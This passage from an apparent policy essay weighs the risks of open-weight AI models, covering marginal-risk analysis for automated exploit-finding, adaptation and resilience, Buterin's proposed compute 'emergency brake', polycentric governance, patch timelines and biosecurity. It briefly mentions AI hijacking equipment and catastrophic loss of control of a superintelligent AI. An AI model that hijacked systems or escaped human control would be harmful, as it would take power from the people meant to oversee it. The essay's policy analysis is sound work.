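Kapoor and colleagues add that variety limits the damage from a single flaw. In 2018, for example, the Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities affected computers almost everywhere because so many used the same families of processor. But open weights may provide less variety than you would expect from the number of models, because the 170,000 models built on Qwen could all have inherited the same weakness.

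### How to estimate marginal risk

Criminals could already commit fraud and write malicious software before they could download language models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore assess marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. They apply a six-step method to examples that include the automated search for software flaws. The table compares their answers with the evidence from 2026.

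| Step | Answer in 2024 | What is different in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws | Models can also turn flaws into working attacks, which needs a separate analysis |
| 2. Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have free tools that find flaws automatically | Attackers also have older open-weight models that nobody can recall |
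| 3. List existing defences | Layers of protection, defenders' own scans and rewards for reporting flaws | Selected defenders also get early access to the best closed models |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals using open models this way | GLM-5.3 built exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, in a test |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders can respond | They can use AI too, and know their own systems better | They find flaws faster, but still have to write and install the fixes |
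| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | Their lead over open-weight models is a matter of months |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion is out of date because testers now have evidence that an open-weight model can do much of an attacker's work, and because the defenders' advantage in tools no longer lasts long. The added risk is probably greatest from criminals with some money but little skill, who gain more than a state that already employs expert hackers.

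The method is useful because it makes people state what they are comparing. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. They found a considerable marginal risk even in 2024 for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made such images much easier to produce and defences were poor.

The rising baseline that Özcan and colleagues objected to is a weakness here too. Suppose each of ten models increases the number of successful attacks by 10% over the one before. Each increase might seem acceptable, but together they would multiply the attacks by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Regulators could avoid this by also comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't assess dangers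 that nobody has thought of.

### Preparing before capabilities spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, start from the assumption that a capability will spread and ask how to reduce the harm it does. They compare this with adapting to climate change, for example by building flood defences as well as cutting emissions. They divide the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against a terrorist who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers, these could include:

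- **Avoidance:** countries cooperate to trace and prosecute attackers, which makes an attempt less attractive.
- **Defence:** software companies use AI to find and patch flaws, and hospitals share warnings about new attacks.
- **Remedy:** the hospital has backup power and has practised restoring its systems.

The remedies are especially valuable because they don't require defenders to guess how an attacker will get in. A backup generator works whether the attacker used Kimi, Claude or no AI. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages and giving defenders access to the best systems while the public versions are still behind. Adaptation therefore works better if at least some developers delay the public release of their newest models.

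In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should put resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, ahead of non-proliferation, which limits how many people can get powerful AI. Non-proliferation can fail completely after one leak or one cheaper training method. It can also leave many products dependent on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could affect many products, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread widely because so many machines ran Windows.

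In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Those tools are free, and defenders adopted them without any ban. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because someone using an older tool usually still had to work out how to turn a flaw into an attack, and GLM-5.3 can do that step as well.

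Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They accept this risk because they consider catastrophic loss of control the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely could agree with almost all their advice on hospitals and software but still reject their advice on open weights.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants cleaner indoor air, early detection of diseases in wastewater, and vaccine designs that any modern medical facility can use. He argues that democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, because otherwise people turn to a powerful protector.

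He found one objection compelling: society may not have time to build all these defences if very powerful AI is only a few years away. One of his answers is to make people legally responsible for harm, including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. New industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their continued use every week.

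This emergency brake would be a very centralised power, even though it would exempt ordinary laptops. It would also require new hardware in most of the world's AI data centres, which could take years to install. Buterin's proposal still matters to this debate because he is a leading advocate of decentralised defence and concluded that such defence might need a central backup.

Governments could also fund safer open models, for example by offering public computing power to developers who, like O'Brien and colleagues, remove dangerous biology from their training data. Universities and companies would then have a good model with fewer dangerous abilities. A terrorist could still choose another model, so public funding would do more to support research and prevent accidental harm than to prevent deliberate mass murder.

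### Many regulators with overlapping powers

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom (2009) argues for action at many levels, from small groups to international bodies, which exchange information and monitor results. Such a system is polycentric, which McGinnis defines as having several authorities with overlapping responsibilities. Ostrom doubted that a single global policy could create enough trust among citizens and companies to work by itself.

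*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies these ideas to AI and argues that such shared governance already exists. The testing of GLM-5.3 gives this view some support. A Japanese government institute, a security company and a competitor all examined the model, and each found something the others might have missed. They could download the weights, so they didn't need a treaty or Zhipu's permission.

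*Responsibility follows control* suggests that model developers test their models, platforms check where files came from and whether anyone has altered them, and product makers limit what an AI system can do without human approval. The essay compares this division of duties with road safety, where carmakers must meet standards and drivers must pass a test. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions.

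Incident reporting suits a decentralised approach well. A hospital in Brazil could warn its national security agency, which could alert software companies and agencies elsewhere without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a channel. If one authority ignored the warning, another could still act on it.

Climate change depends on total effort, so a city that cuts its emissions helps even if its neighbour doesn't. But keeping a model that could cause a catastrophe private is a weakest-link problem, so the most permissive authority would decide the outcome for everyone. Overlapping authorities are therefore much better at finding problems and organising defences than at keeping such a model private.

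### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders have roughly four to seven months to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them before an open-weight model catches up. If writing a fix takes two months and users then patch half the remaining vulnerable machines each month, 25% of the machines would still be vulnerable after a four-month lag, but only about 3% after a seven-month lag.

Hospitals and power companies often update more slowly because they can't easily switch off their equipment. If they took six months to update half their machines, 79% would still be vulnerable after a four-month lag and 56% after seven, and an attacker may need only one. Large technology companies could plausibly update in time, but many of the organisations that people depend on most could not.

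Defenders would have more time if they got access to a model before its public launch. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but Kapoor and Narayanan think such efforts are not enough on their own. They want governments to arrange AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and small public agencies, and to pay people who report flaws, including flaws in products that technology companies don't make. Automatic updates would also help.

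### Biology is harder

In his reply to the industry letter, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He expects defence to take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. He wants the safety tests he has called for to determine whether a model helps attackers or defenders more.

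Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can guard those. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, whichever AI model the customer used. However, an attacker might need only one company that doesn't check its orders, and better AI may reduce the need for practical skill. Two studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models added little to what people could learn online about biological attacks, but those studies date from early 2024 and today's models are far stronger.

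Buterin's defences have the advantage of working before anyone has a vaccine. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others. Air filters that halved transmission would reduce this to 1.5. If 60% of infected people then wore masks or stayed home, and this cut their own transmission by 70%, the average would fall to

1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87,

so the outbreak would shrink. For a virus that normally spreads to eight people, the same measures would leave the average at 2.3, and the outbreak would keep growing. Installing filters in most buildings would also take far longer than seven months. Governments should start now, but until such defences exist, relying on resilience alone is a much bigger gamble in biology than in computer security.

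### Who pays for poorer countries' defences?

Using AI to look for security weaknesses is fairly cheap. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 at each of 10,000 hospitals would cost about $4.6 million, based on the price of about $46 per attempt in UK AISI's simulated attacks. Paying skilled people to fix the weaknesses and replacing equipment that its maker no longer updates are more expensive.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments, philanthropists and companies fund adaptation, but they don't say who should pay in countries that can't afford it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments neglect resilience even at home because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with an executive order.

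Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for disease monitoring abroad, because an outbreak anywhere can reach them. They have less reason to protect a hospital in Ghana from hackers, since most of the harm would stay in Ghana. A fund like the one that helped poorer countries follow the Montreal Protocol could cover both if it found contributors. Without such a fund, open weights would give poorer countries useful models but leave them to pay for protection against other people's misuse of them.

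### Does openness spread power if computing power stays concentrated?

Amodei says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running models takes so much computing power, and that open models only partly solve this. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he still favours rules that leave room for open models. His company benefits from the concentration he describes, but Kapoor and colleagues, who are much more favourable to open models, agree that the solution is only partial. They expect open models to increase competition among companies that build AI products, but not among the few that make chips or sell computing power.

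How much this matters depends on whether people need a good model or many copies of it. A hospital with eight suitable chips can run the same model as a company with 100,000, and may get equally good answers about a patient. But the company can do 12,500 times as much work at once, which is a huge advantage in scientific research, searching for software flaws, or trying to dominate a market or a country.

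Open weights therefore give people independence more than equality. They make it harder for one company or government to cut off everyone's access or decide what every model may say, and they let outsiders check safety claims. Giving more people the power to use AI on a large scale would also require distributing chips more widely, perhaps through the public computing programmes that the letter's signatories requested. Even then, universities and smaller countries would depend on large developers such as Moonshot or Amazon to publish their next models.
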